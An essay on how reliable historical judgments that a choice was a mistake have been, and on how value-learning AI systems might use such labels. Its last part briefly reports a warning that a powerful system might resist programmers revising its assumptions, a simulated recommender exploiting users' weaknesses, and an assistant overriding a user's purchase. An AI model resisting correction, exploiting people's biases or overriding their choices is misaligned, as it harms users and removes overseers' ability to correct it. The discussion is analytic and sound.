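Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar use of history. Scientific realists believe that very successful theories are at least approximately true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied that for every successful old theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that do not. Physicists once made good predictions by treating heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. If six out of seven successful past theories were false, perhaps most of today's are too. This argument is called the *pessimistic induction*. People reason the same way when they say that because our ancestors wrongly condemned left-handedness and novels, our own condemnations are probably wrong too.

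Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the conclusion does not follow even if Laudan had his history right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use a medical test to illustrate the problem. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, but only one of them will be ill. The test is quite accurate, yet 98% of its positive results are wrong because the disease is so rare.

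Laudan's six out of seven might likewise mean that success is a poor sign of truth. Or it might mean that true theories used to be rare, in which case today's successful theories could be doing much better. The same thing can happen with labels, as these invented figures for 1,000 common choices show:

| | Harmful choices | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
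| **The past** | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| **Today, if most harmful choices have gone** | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| **Today, if evidence has improved** | 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |

In the first two rows, society labels 80% of the harmful choices and 10% of the harmless ones as harmful, so its judgment is equally good in both. The share of these labels that are right still falls from 47% to 14%, because fewer harmful choices remain. In the last row, better evidence has reduced the share of harmless choices labeled harmful to 1%. A historian who knew only the 47% could not tell which of the other rows describes the present.

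Even a fair sample of old cases would not solve this. Magnus and Callender compare sampling old cases to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second one and drawing only from the second. The draws show what is in the first urn only if the two have the same mixture, and the disagreement is about whether the past and present have the same mixture.

Magnus and Callender quote Lewis as saying that a sound argument from history would need a survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful. For judgments that a choice was a mistake, this means studying choices that society did not condemn as well as those it did. But Magnus and Callender doubt that there is any neutral way to count theories, and choices are not much easier to count, since "drinking" could be one choice or twenty.

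Later events can show whether a factual label was right, but they don't confirm theories or purely moral labels in the same way. In the medical example, infected people eventually develop symptoms, so doctors can find out how often the test was right. Harmful choices are more like the disease, since enough smokers eventually get lung cancer for researchers to notice. A base rate for factual health warnings is therefore possible in principle, though nobody has yet drawn a good enough sample to measure it.

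Magnus and Callender think that the realists' argument from miracles makes the same mistake as Laudan's, but other philosophers still dispute this. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the accusation wrongly assumes a random sample of theories. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) defends the realists by arguing that they make claims only about well-established theories, so the record of current theories in general is irrelevant. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, rejects another philosopher's defence and sees little hope for a purely probabilistic version of the argument.

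The point about well-established theories also applies to these judgments. The judgment that smoking is a mistake rests on case-control studies, cohort studies and a known mechanism. A list of eighteenth-century sermons about novels is a poor basis for estimating the chance that it is wrong.

A more modest version of the pessimistic induction holds up against all these objections. It claims only that a judgment can be confident, respectable and almost universal, and still be wrong. One clear example of an overturned label is enough to prove this. Even a hundred examples picked from memory would not show how often it happens.

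Magnus and Callender advise philosophers to argue about particular cases, as physicists did when experiments convinced them that atoms exist. When judging labels, however, the general record still matters if the particular evidence is weak. Suppose one person starts with Mazur's 58% as the share of warnings that are true, and another starts with 20%. Both see a study whose results would be twice as likely if a new warning were true than if it were false. The first should now be 73% confident in the warning and the second 33%, so they still disagree about whether it is probably right. If the results were 20 times as likely, their confidence would be 97% and 83%, and the choice of base rate would matter much less.

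The last table gives the main result of each count, with a range showing how much that result could change under a different scoring rule or, for Mazur, by chance. None of the ranges accounts for how the cases were selected.

| Count | What the share measures | Main result | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mazur** | Controversial health warnings that were valid | 58% | 41–74% | Chance, with only 31 cases |
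| **Hansen and Tickner** | Alleged false alarms that were false | 5% | 5–68% | Whether everything except a "real risk" counts as false |
| **Prasad and colleagues** | Established medical practices that failed when tested | 40% | 40–62% | Whether inconclusive tests count as failures |
| **Herrera-Perez and colleagues** | Established medical practices that failed in randomised trials | 24% | 13–24% | Whether a systematic review must confirm the failure |

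## Signs that separated true warnings from false ones

Mazur's 58% is a reasonable starting point for a reader who knows only that a warning caused a controversy. Readers usually also know who issued the warning and what else is in the news, and they can sometimes see how good the evidence is. These details could matter more than the overall rate if true warnings already looked different from false ones when they first appeared.

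### Who gave the warning

Mazur looked for differences between true and false warnings in his 31 cases, which included asbestos, mercury pollution, X-rays and oral contraceptives, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). The clearest difference was the source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings that appeared alone were also true more often than those that arrived when people were already worried about other threats. Warnings that journalists or their sources had pushed hard were true about as often as those that got routine coverage, so heavy publicity is no reason to dismiss a danger.

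These invented figures fit both his total of 18 true warnings and a gap of just over two to one:

| *Invented split* | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientists** | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| **Officials and campaigners** | 6 | 10 | 38% |

If the source made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the scientists' favour would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence because Mazur compared several features, and the more features someone tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Later evidence could also change the verdicts. If it reversed two of the scientists' twelve successes and two of the others' ten failures, the success rates would be 67% for the scientists and 50% for the others.

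Hansen and Tickner accepted a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted on it. Officials were therefore bound to be involved in all four cases, which shouldn't be counted as further evidence against them. Hansen and Tickner saw few similarities in why people had believed in the four dangers, and concluded that each risk is unique. Four cases are too few to establish that, but they give some reason not to expect a formula for telling true warnings from false ones.

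The best-known exception to Mazur's pattern is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides such as DDT. Carson had some scientific training, but Mazur counts her as a journalist and citizen because she was not doing research at a scientific institution. Her warning was not isolated either. The reviewer in Resources points out that her readers remembered the cranberry scare, which was false, and thalidomide, which was not. Both of Mazur's signs therefore counted against her, yet DDT did turn out to be disastrous for birds of prey. (Whether it causes cancer in people has been harder to settle.)

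Wakefield's study of autism and the MMR vaccine is an exception in the other direction, because it was a false warning from a researcher at a London teaching hospital, published in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

Mazur's result on publicity also applies only to warnings that the press reported. Lawless's team started with more than 200 episodes from the news media and chose 45 for study without following strict rules. Mazur could therefore compare warnings that got heavy coverage with those that got ordinary coverage, but not with those the press ignored.

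### A measured harm that grows with the dose

When the evidence behind a warning can be found, two signs help in judging it. One is that someone has measured the harm against a comparison group, and the other is a *dose-response pattern*, in which greater exposure does more damage. The death rates Burney gave for smoking showed this pattern, so anyone who blames a hidden gene instead must also explain why the gene is more common among heavier smokers.

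But a faulty comparison can also produce a dose-response pattern. In 1981 Brian MacMahon and colleagues at Harvard reported that, compared with people who drank no coffee, people who drank up to two cups a day had 1.8 times the risk of pancreatic cancer, and people who drank more had 2.7 times the risk. Later studies mostly failed to find the link. Many of the comparison patients had digestive illnesses and had probably cut down on coffee because it upset their stomachs.

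Suppose coffee is harmless, and of every 100 people 20 drink none, 40 drink a little and 40 drink a lot. The cancer patients will match these figures. If 5 of the light drinkers and 10 of the heavy drinkers in the comparison group have given up coffee, that group will contain 35 non-drinkers, 35 light drinkers and 30 heavy drinkers. The odds ratio is then (40 × 35) ÷ (20 × 35) = 2.0 for light drinking and (40 × 35) ÷ (20 × 30) = 2.3 for heavy drinking. The results would show a dose-response pattern even though coffee has no effect on cancer.

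In 2008 Paolo Boffetta and five other researchers argued that epidemiology is particularly prone to false positives like this. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, a reply by other epidemiologists, accepts that they happen but argues that the processes that produce them can also hide real dangers. A badly chosen comparison group made coffee look dangerous, but the kind of comparison group Korteweg worried about would have made smoking look safer than it was.

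### Agreement between different methods

Agreement between methods that could go wrong in different ways is a better sign of a true warning than repeated results from one method. Repeating a flawed study doesn't remove the flaw, which was Fisher's complaint about the nineteen smoking surveys. But the smoking research also had agreement between case-control studies, cohort studies and mouse experiments, which had different weaknesses.

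The number of studies matters less than whether one mistake could have spoiled them all. If three methods each have a 20% chance of wrongly pointing to harm, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. If they rely on the same bad records, that figure could be as high as 20%.

The warnings against saccharin and against giving peanuts to infants both lacked this agreement between methods. The first depended heavily on rat studies, and the second mostly on plausible reasoning. But the evidence for a real danger may also lack it in the early years. In 1970 the evidence against putting babies to sleep on their fronts consisted of two case-control studies, and a parent who insisted on several methods would have ignored it. Disagreement between good methods is a reason to doubt a warning, but if only one method has been tried, that is mainly a reason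 to try another.

### Harm that remains without stigma

Disapproval of a habit can cause the harm that seems to justify the disapproval. Suppose that in a town that despises some habit and sacks anyone caught at it, 30% of people with the habit are depressed, compared with 10% of their neighbours. In a more tolerant town, the figures are 12% and 10%. If the towns are otherwise alike, disapproval accounts for about 18 points of the first town's 20-point gap. But the towns may differ in other ways, since happier people may have been the ones who could afford to move to the tolerant town.

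One sign of a true warning is that the choice causes harm even when people accept it. Smoking meets this test, because Doll and Hill's patients developed lung cancer when nearly all men smoked and few people minded. Accepted choices later judged mistakes generally meet it, because disapproval that did not exist could not have caused the harm. The test is more useful for choices that society has long condemned. Left-handed children, for example, were often miserable at school, but largely because teachers forced them to use the other hand.

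The test can be very hard to apply to illegal drugs. Some users die from the drug itself, and others die because they bought a powder of unknown strength from a criminal. Researchers can't fully separate the two while the law stays the same. Stigma may also outlast a change in the law, so users may still face social punishment during a decade of legal tolerance.

### The view of the people labelled

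About 90% of smokers in a four-country survey said they would not start if they could choose again. Their regret deserves some weight because they know what they get from cigarettes. People who have quit know life both with and without the habit, but they are not a fair sample, because those whom the habit suited had less reason to quit. Suppose 100 people take up a hobby, 70 enjoy it and continue, and 30 dislike it and quit. All 30 will be glad they quit, and a researcher who interviews only them will conclude that the hobby was a mistake for everyone, when it was a mistake for 30%. It is better to ask both groups, or to find people who stopped for an unrelated reason, such as moving somewhere they could not continue.

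Stigma can also distort the answers. A gay man who consulted a psychiatrist in 1955 might sincerely have asked for a cure because he feared arrest. His request would have been good evidence that he was unhappy but poor evidence about why. Even honest answers concern only the chooser's own aims.

### Which moral arguments gain ground

When a label makes no measurable factual claim, people may look at which way opinion is moving and assume that the winning side will turn out to be right. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied what makes opinion move by comparing arguments on 33 moral issues with survey trends from 94 societies.

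Their theory distinguishes arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which appeal to nearly everyone, from arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, which appeal much more to people they call moral conservatives than to moral liberals. A position has an *argument advantage* if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite position.

In a small version of their model, a society has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group accept a practice that has the advantage in arguments. Everyone hears one argument from a person picked at random. An argument against the listener's view changes a conservative's mind 10% of the time, whichever side it supports. It changes a liberal's mind 10% of the time if it favours the practice, but only 4% of the time if it opposes the practice.

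Of the 500 liberals who reject the practice, 250 hear an argument for it and 25 change their minds. Of the 500 who accept it, 250 hear an argument against it and only 10 change their minds. Support among liberals rises from 500 to 515, while support among conservatives stays the same because 25 switch each way. In the next round, slightly more of the arguments in circulation favour the practice, so conservatives start to drift towards it too, and the whole society gradually follows.

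The surveys support the theory. Positions with the advantage tended to gain ground, and the effect was stronger in societies that relied more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between a policy's advantage and its trend in support, across 35 moral policies. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) gives forecasts up to 2030, which can be checked against later surveys. But Strimling told Nautilus that the process cannot work unless people discuss the issue.

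A position can gain support in this way without being right. In the example, the conservatives shift only because they hear one side more often, whether or not the practice hurts anybody. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* describes how researchers measure the advantage by asking people which arguments apply to a position, and compares answers from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. Agreement on the answers would mean that people know what can be said for a position. The claim could still be false, as it was when officials told parents that peanuts would harm their babies.

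People also cite harm when something else seems to explain their opinions. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work both said harm was very important to their view. But their general concern about harm did not predict which side they took, while concern for fairness predicted support and concern for purity predicted opposition.

False claims about harm may well lose eventually. A defender of the trend could argue that they should, because claims about harm are easier to check than claims about purity. But the success of Strimling and colleagues' model is not evidence that they will, because the model treats the arguments as fixed.

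### Smoking and homosexuality

Psychiatrists who classed homosexuality as a disorder before 1973 knew it mainly from patients who had sought help because they were unhappy. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker studied 30 gay men and 30 straight men who were not in treatment. She matched the groups for age, education and intelligence, gave the men personality tests, and asked experts to judge the results without knowing which men were gay. The experts rated about two-thirds of each group as having average or better adjustment, and could not reliably pick out the gay men.

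Hooker's sample was small, and some of her tests used inkblots, which are a doubtful measure of mental health. A test that measures nothing will also show no difference between two groups. But psychiatrists of the time trusted these tests, so her result was a serious problem for anyone who claimed that the tests could reveal the disorder.

The signs distinguish this label from the one on smoking fairly well:

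| Sign | Smoking, by 1964 | Homosexuality as a disorder, by 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised institution** | Yes | Yes |
| **Measured harm that grows with the dose** | Yes | No, and Hooker's comparison found no difference |
| **Different methods agree** | Yes | No |
| **Harm remains without stigma** | Yes | Unknown, since stigma was nearly everywhere |
| **People labelled agree** | Later surveys found that most wanted to stop | Some patients did, but gay campaigners rejected the label |

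This comparison illustrates the signs but does not validate them. Anyone choosing signs today knows how both cases ended, and the success of the smoking research is one reason people look for dose-response patterns. Mazur also looked for his pattern in cases whose outcomes he had already judged. A fair test would apply the signs to cases that nobody used to choose them. Most of the 200 or so episodes that Lawless's team first collected would be suitable, provided that one person recorded the signs and another separately judged the outcomes.

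### When doctors were confident and wrong

Medical opinion about masturbation is the strongest counterexample to trusting a recognised source. In 1760 the respected Swiss physician Samuel-Auguste Tissot published a book blaming it for a long list of diseases. Nineteenth-century asylum doctors, including some of the most eminent in Britain, blamed it for insanity. For generations, families who asked the best available expert would have got the wrong answer.

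Asylum doctors who blamed masturbation for insanity had seen their patients do it, but they had not measured how common it was among sane people. When Alfred Kinsey surveyed American men in the 1940s, he found that about 92% had masturbated. A habit that common will appear in nearly every asylum patient's history whether or not it does any harm. Common habits can still be harmful, since 96% of the comparison patients in Doll and Hill's study of lung cancer had smoked. But Doll and Hill counted smokers among patients both with and without the disease, while the asylum doctors made no such comparison.

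Checking for the first of the further signs, a harm measured against a comparison group, would therefore have exposed the error. Asking patients how they felt might have made the error worse, because many had read the warnings and were terrified.

Mazur's result may still hold for the period he studied. The sign he used was whether a warning came from ordinary scientific research at a recognised institution, and the asylum doctors worked at recognised institutions but had little research of that kind.

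### Counterfeit signs and manufactured doubt

Anyone who knows which signs people trust can try to fake them. The tobacco companies paid for favorable research, and Hansen and Tickner describe how other regulated businesses recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if someone linked their products to a hazard. This let the businesses use the credibility of the kind of source that did best in Mazur's cases.

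Campaigners can also gain credibility from a respected name. The statistician Gelman (2018) discusses an article in the well-known journal *Child Development* on how wireless technology might harm children. He had not read it in detail, but he saw no reason to believe its claims and found it odd that a psychology journal had published an article with no psychology in it. A journal's reputation is weaker evidence for an article's claims when the subject is outside its reviewers' expertise.

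Honest studies can also create a false impression. Suppose a product doubles a risk, but a small study has only a one-in-five chance of detecting this. A manufacturer who pays for ten such studies can expect about eight to find no significant link, and can truthfully announce that most studies found none. A campaigner can do the reverse by testing a harmless product against 20 unrelated diseases, which gives a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" link by luck. The remedy in both cases is to combine all the studies, including unpublished ones, instead of counting how many came out each way.

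Most people don't have time to weigh the evidence themselves, so they rely on whether experts agree. Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that they can judge this well. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can find out what trustworthy scientists believe about global warming. Sandman (2017), a risk communication consultant, is more doubtful. He thinks experts' policy preferences often influence their views of the facts, and that an apparent consensus may not be real or may not come from their expertise.

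Public disagreement can also be misleading. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington attacked Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's work on collapsing stars, and some accounts claim the whole field turned against it. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) points out that Niels Bohr, Wolfgang Pauli and many others still supported Chandrasekhar, but quietly, to avoid offending Eddington.

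Johnson (2023) tested how 3,150 Americans responded to seven cues about scientists on opposite sides of real disputes, including whether others had replicated their results, which side had the majority and who employed the scientists. Research like this measures what people find persuasive, so a public relations firm could use it as easily as a careful reader.

### A graded checklist

People who are good at judging warnings may not be able to explain how they do it. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) reviewed a book on warnings by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy. The reviewer thought Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had managed to explain their method. A written checklist probably leaves out some of what such people notice.

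The signs also overlap, because scientists at a good institution are more likely to have measured the harm properly. So two signs from the same study should count for little more than one. All the weights in the table are judgments, and the last column gives the basis for using each item.

| Question | Weight if the answer is yes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Do methods with different weaknesses agree that there is harm?** | Strong support for the label | Judgment, from cases such as smoking |
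| **Has someone measured the harm against a fair comparison group, and does it grow with the dose?** | Strong support | Judgment, with coffee as a known failure |
| **Does the harm remain where people accept the choice and nobody punishes it?** | Strong support, especially for a choice long condemned | Judgment |
| **Do people who continue and people who have stopped both call it a mistake, when they can answer without fear?** | Moderate support, but only on the chooser's own aims | Judgment, helped by survey data on smokers |
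| **Did the warning come from ordinary research at a recognised institution?** | Moderate support | Data, from Mazur's 31 cases |
| **Did it appear when no other scares were in the news?** | Weak support | Data, from the same 31 cases |
| **Does the main evidence, for or against, come from people who would profit if others believed it?** | Give that evidence less weight, and look for independent studies | Judgment, supported by company documents |
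| **Is the warning getting a great deal of publicity?** | None either way | Data, from the same 31 cases |
| **Are moral arguments about harm and fairness winning people over?** | None by itself | Data on what becomes popular, and judgment that popularity is not truth |
| **Are eminent people confident, without having compared anything?** | None | Judgment, from cases such as masturbation |

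## Using the record in a system that learns human values

A careful reader can apply the checklist to one warning at a time, but an AI system that shops or drives for millions of people would have to judge every habit it encounters and decide whether to go along with it. Researchers have mostly worked on an earlier step, getting a system to recognise that people make mistakes at all.

### Teaching a system that people err

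Most value learners assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to

*e*^(*α* × score),

where the score is how good the option looks to him and *α* is how reliably he picks the better-looking one. If *α* is 1 and one option scores a point more than its only rival, he picks it 73% of the time. The formula allows for slips, but the slips are random. It has no room for a man who gives in to the same temptation every night.

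Evans and colleagues kept the formula but let the scores be wrong. A person in their model can hold false beliefs. He can also discount the future hyperbolically, as Bernard did, though the steepness can vary from person to person. The system is not told in advance what he wants, what he believes, how impatient he is or how often he slips. It uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of these make his behaviour likely, so it infers his wants and his errors together.

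They tested the idea on imaginary people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets out for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. She is naive about her future temptation, as Clare was about her cigarettes. Beth foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and reaches the cafe.

In one test, a person has lunch three times. Twice she eats doughnuts, and once she takes Beth's longer route to the cafe. A standard learner infers from the counts that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as an error. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, even though she chose it less often, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to walk out of her way to avoid them.

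A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the assumptions. It rises if the system initially assigns a low probability to large random slips. Evans and colleagues showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points that includes an even split. The experiment shows that people don't just count choices, but it is only weak evidence that they agree with the model.

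Agreement would not have proved the model right either, since the walker is invented and has no real preference to check it against. Evans and colleagues recognised this and listed finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority for later work.

### When the model of error is wrong

A system can badly misjudge what a person values if it doesn't account for the kind of mistake she is making. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a student who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last possible day. After she has relaxed for six days, a system that allows only for random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, while one that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. When she finally does the work, the simpler system treats all nine days as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started.

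An assistant using the simpler learner might have cancelled her reminders on the sixth day. It would make the same error with a smoker who keeps postponing his attempt to quit.

Missing information causes similar trouble. If a man walks to a cafe that has already closed, a system that assumes he knew the opening hours may infer that he likes walking. If he takes a useless medicine, he may believe it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want the side effects. Each explanation implies something different about what he wants.

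Getting better at predicting behaviour does little to help a learner correct these errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models him as enjoying boring tasks predicts his behaviour correctly 99% of the time. Likewise, if a smoker tries to quit on one day of the year, a system that predicts he will smoke every day is right on the other 364. Modelling his wish to stop would improve its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point.

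The obvious remedy, a longer list of human errors for the system, is only as good as current knowledge of human rationality and may omit important biases, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The list may also include things that are not errors. Programmers working from the American psychiatric manual of 1952 would have listed a gay man's desires as symptoms. A system built to assume present bias in everyone may treat Dan, who smokes because he has weighed it up and likes it, the same way as Clare.

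### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour assumes that nobody knows the planner. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that for people who discount hyperbolically, knowing the planner is not enough to identify the reward, so programmers would face this problem even if their model of error were exactly right.

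They illustrate this kind of discounting with a gym. Buying a membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards +30. A customer we can call Frank discounts the future as Bernard did, so exercise one step away counts for half and the benefit two steps away for a third. At the desk, he scores the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he buys the membership. On the gym floor, exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away. He now scores exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home without doing it.

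Now take an invented second customer, George, who discounts in the same way but likes owning a membership card and gets nothing from exercise:

| | Frank | George |
|---|---|---|
| **Buying the membership** | −1 | +1 |
| **Exercising** | −16 | −1 |
| **Benefit afterwards** | +30 | 0 |
| **Score for buying, at the desk** | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for exercising, at the gym** | −1 | −1 |
| **Full value of buying and exercising** | +13 | 0 |
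| **Full value of buying and going home** | −1 | +1 |

Going home scores 0 for both men. Their scores match at every choice, so they behave identically, even in how often they slip at random. An observer who watched them forever and knew exactly how they discount still couldn't tell which one to push towards the treadmill. A push would help Frank a great deal but leave George worse off.

Skalse and Abate show that the same problem arises beyond gyms, in nearly any set of choices that eventually ends. Whatever a hyperbolic discounter wants, some other set of wants would produce the same behaviour but call for different choices from a patient person. The proof covers naive people like Frank, people who foresee their own weakness, and people who stick to their original plan.

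The proof does not show that the rival explanation is likely, and most people would guess that a man who buys a membership and stays at home is Frank, because they know what gyms are for. Offering the men a different choice could also help tell them apart. Suppose the gym takes 0.2 off the price for anyone who commits to exercising. Frank, who thinks he will exercise anyway, scores the deal at 1.2 and accepts it. George scores it at 1 + 0.2 − 1/2 = 0.7, which is worse than the ordinary membership, so he refuses.

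Smokers provide this kind of evidence when they bet against themselves. It narrows the possibilities but doesn't reduce them to one, so a system still needs outside information about which wants are plausible. Mistake labels could supply some of that information.

### A definition or a piece of evidence

Programmers could put a label into a system in different ways. Armstrong would use it to help define what a person wants. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labelled examples used to train a machine to sort pictures.

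The blog post *Normative assumptions* explains how people make such assumptions without noticing. In experiments on *anchoring*, people who hear a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who hear a low one. Almost everyone calls this a bias. If the seller compliments some customers and insults others, the flattered ones will probably offer more, but that seems less like a bias. If the exchange will be broadcast, paying more after a compliment and less after an insult looks reasonable. In each version something other than the product changes the price, and people call this an error only when they have already decided that the thing shouldn't matter.

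A commenter added that no pattern of choices could prove them right. Someone might enjoy being swayed by random numbers and be happy to pay for it. We dismiss this possibility because people don't generally care about such things, but we can't learn that fact about psychology from their choices alone.

This account is persuasive about anchoring, but it is dangerous when applied to labels like those on smoking or peanuts. Suppose that in 2000 programmers had built a system whose definition of what parents want labeled feeding peanuts to infants a mistake. A mother who gave her baby peanut butter would by definition have been acting against her own wishes. If she calmly explained her reasons, the system would have counted the explanation as further evidence of her mistake. The LEAP trial's finding that avoiding peanuts made allergy more likely would not have changed the system's conclusion,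 because trial results cannot refute a definition.

The programmers could still change the definition themselves. Gorman and Armstrong expect them to do this by trying some assumptions, watching what the system does and refining the assumptions. But they warn that a powerful system might resist, since new assumptions would change its current goals.

The system can instead treat the label as evidence, like a report from a witness who is often right. It starts with an estimate of how often labels of that kind have proved correct, and adjusts it when new studies appear. Such a system would have been cautious about peanuts in 2000 because of officials' warnings, less cautious in 2008 when they withdrew the advice, and much less cautious after the trial in 2015.

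One objection is that nobody can estimate how often a witness is right without another way to find out the truth. Mazur could check whether a chemical caused cancer, but no laboratory can check whether Bernard's resolution to quit, rather than his smoking, expresses his real wishes. *Normative assumptions* raises a similar objection to training a system on a database of lies. People have to decide which statements are lies, so the system ends up using some people's biases to judge other people's.

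Many labels contain a factual claim that a system can use to correct a person's beliefs without changing what he wants. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things for their expected effects, so a learner should represent why they want something as well as how much. Suppose a man gets 5 units of pleasure from a lifetime of smoking and would give up 100 units to avoid lung cancer. He thinks smoking adds 1 percentage point to his risk, so he scores it at 5 − 1 = 4. If the true figure is 7 points, the system can keep his values, replace the false belief and get 5 − 7 = −2.

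This calculation gives the system a reason to think he would stop if he knew the facts. It doesn't settle whether the system should help him smoke in the meantime, a question De Font-Reaulx raises and leaves open.

Bernard already knows the facts, so a system has to assume something about which of his wishes count. It could use one general assumption for every habit, such as the own-standards test. Labeling smoking a mistake then means predicting that most smokers, given accurate information and time to think, will want to stop. Researchers can test that prediction, and if it is wrong for smoking or any other habit, nobody has to rewrite the system.

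Infante and his colleagues would still object, rightly, that the own-standards test favours reflection over impulse. A more cautious system could use several tests and act only when they agree, though Bernheim and colleagues' experiment suggests that they often won't. The system has to keep some normative assumption fixed. It is safer to fix one about how people should judge their own choices than many about which choices are bad, because evidence can correct the system's views about particular choices if they are left open.

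### A list of weaknesses

Any system that learns where people go wrong could also use that information against them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a website that recommended one video a day to each of 150 users. Each video matched a user's real tastes to some degree, and also used tricks, such as cliffhangers, that worked better on some users than on others. The website's goal was to get users to watch to the end.

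A system that knew both users' tastes and their weaknesses succeeded about 77% of the time, while one that always chose the video the user would most enjoy succeeded about 46% of the time. But users of the first system ended up worse off than if they had done something else, scoring about −2.4 a day, compared with +3 for users of the second.

The figures follow from how Gorman and Armstrong set up the simulation, so they don't measure the harm that real websites do. But they show why it matters who receives a list of mistake labels. A company that earns money from each cigarette Bernard buys could use a perfect model of his impatience to decide when to offer him a discount.

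### From 58% to a decision

Suppose an assistant orders Emma's groceries, and she has a certain soft drink every evening. Manufacturers dispute a public warning that the drink damages the kidneys. This case is invented except for its starting point, Mazur's finding that 58% of such controversial warnings proved valid.

The assistant checks one item from the checklist and finds a study in which kidney damage, measured against a fair comparison group, rises with the amount people drink. Nobody has measured how often true and false warnings have such a study behind them. Assume that 60% of true ones do and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 warnings, 58 are true and about 35 of those have the study. Of the 42 false ones, about 8 have it. The chance that this warning is true is therefore

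(0.6 × 58) ÷ (0.6 × 58 + 0.2 × 42) = 0.81.

If the assistant had looked for such a study and found none, the figure would have fallen from 58% to 41% under the same assumptions.

The 81% is the chance that the drink is harmful, but the assistant needs the chance that Emma is making a mistake. She may know about her kidneys and still prefer the drink. Suppose 70% of people who understood the danger would want to give it up. Then the chance that her order is a mistake by her own standards is 0.81 × 0.7, or about 57%. Programmers who skipped this step would treat a well-supported health warning as permission to overrule everyone who ignores it.

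The assistant can take her behaviour at face value and order the drink, tell her about the study and ask what she wants, or override her by leaving the drink out. Call the chance that the order is a mistake *q*, the cost of failing to act on a real mistake *F*, and the cost of wrongly overriding her *W*. Ordering has an expected cost of *q* × *F*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *W*. Overriding is therefore better than ordering only if

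*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *F*).

Page's rule for warnings also applies here, to one person's choice. If wrongly overriding Emma is three times as bad as failing to act, the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. Her 56% is well below that, although the 81% would have been above it.

Asking has a cost too, because it takes her time and she may answer carelessly. If *F* is 1, *W* is 3 and asking costs 0.2 altogether, the expected costs are:

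| Chance that the order is a mistake | Order it | Inform and ask | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | **0.10** | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| **56%** | 0.56 | **0.20** | 1.32 |
| **81%** | 0.81 | **0.20** | 0.57 |
| **95%** | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.15** |

Asking is the best response whenever *q* is between 20% and about 93%, so the exact starting point matters less than it seems. If the true share of valid warnings were 41% or 74%, the two ends of Mazur's interval, Emma's 56% would become 47% or 63%, and the assistant should still ask.

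The result depends on asking being useful and little trouble, which it isn't always. Clare will sincerely say every morning that she plans to quit tomorrow, and Bernard will answer differently at night and with a cigarette in his hand. Being asked every day also becomes annoying. The assistant would do better to ask Clare once, at a calm moment, whether she wants to keep ordering the drink and whether it should hold her to her answer later.

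The factor of three is a judgment, but there are good reasons to set *W* above *F*. Emma can stop buying a drink next week if she learns more, but she may never find out that an assistant has been removing it. The same assistant may also serve millions of people, so one false label would cause the same error millions of times.

Overriding people's choices also prevents them from producing the evidence that could expose a false label. Researchers suspected that the advice against peanuts was wrong after comparing Israeli babies, who ate them, with British babies, who did not. If one assistant had kept peanuts away from infants in both countries, they could not have made the comparison.

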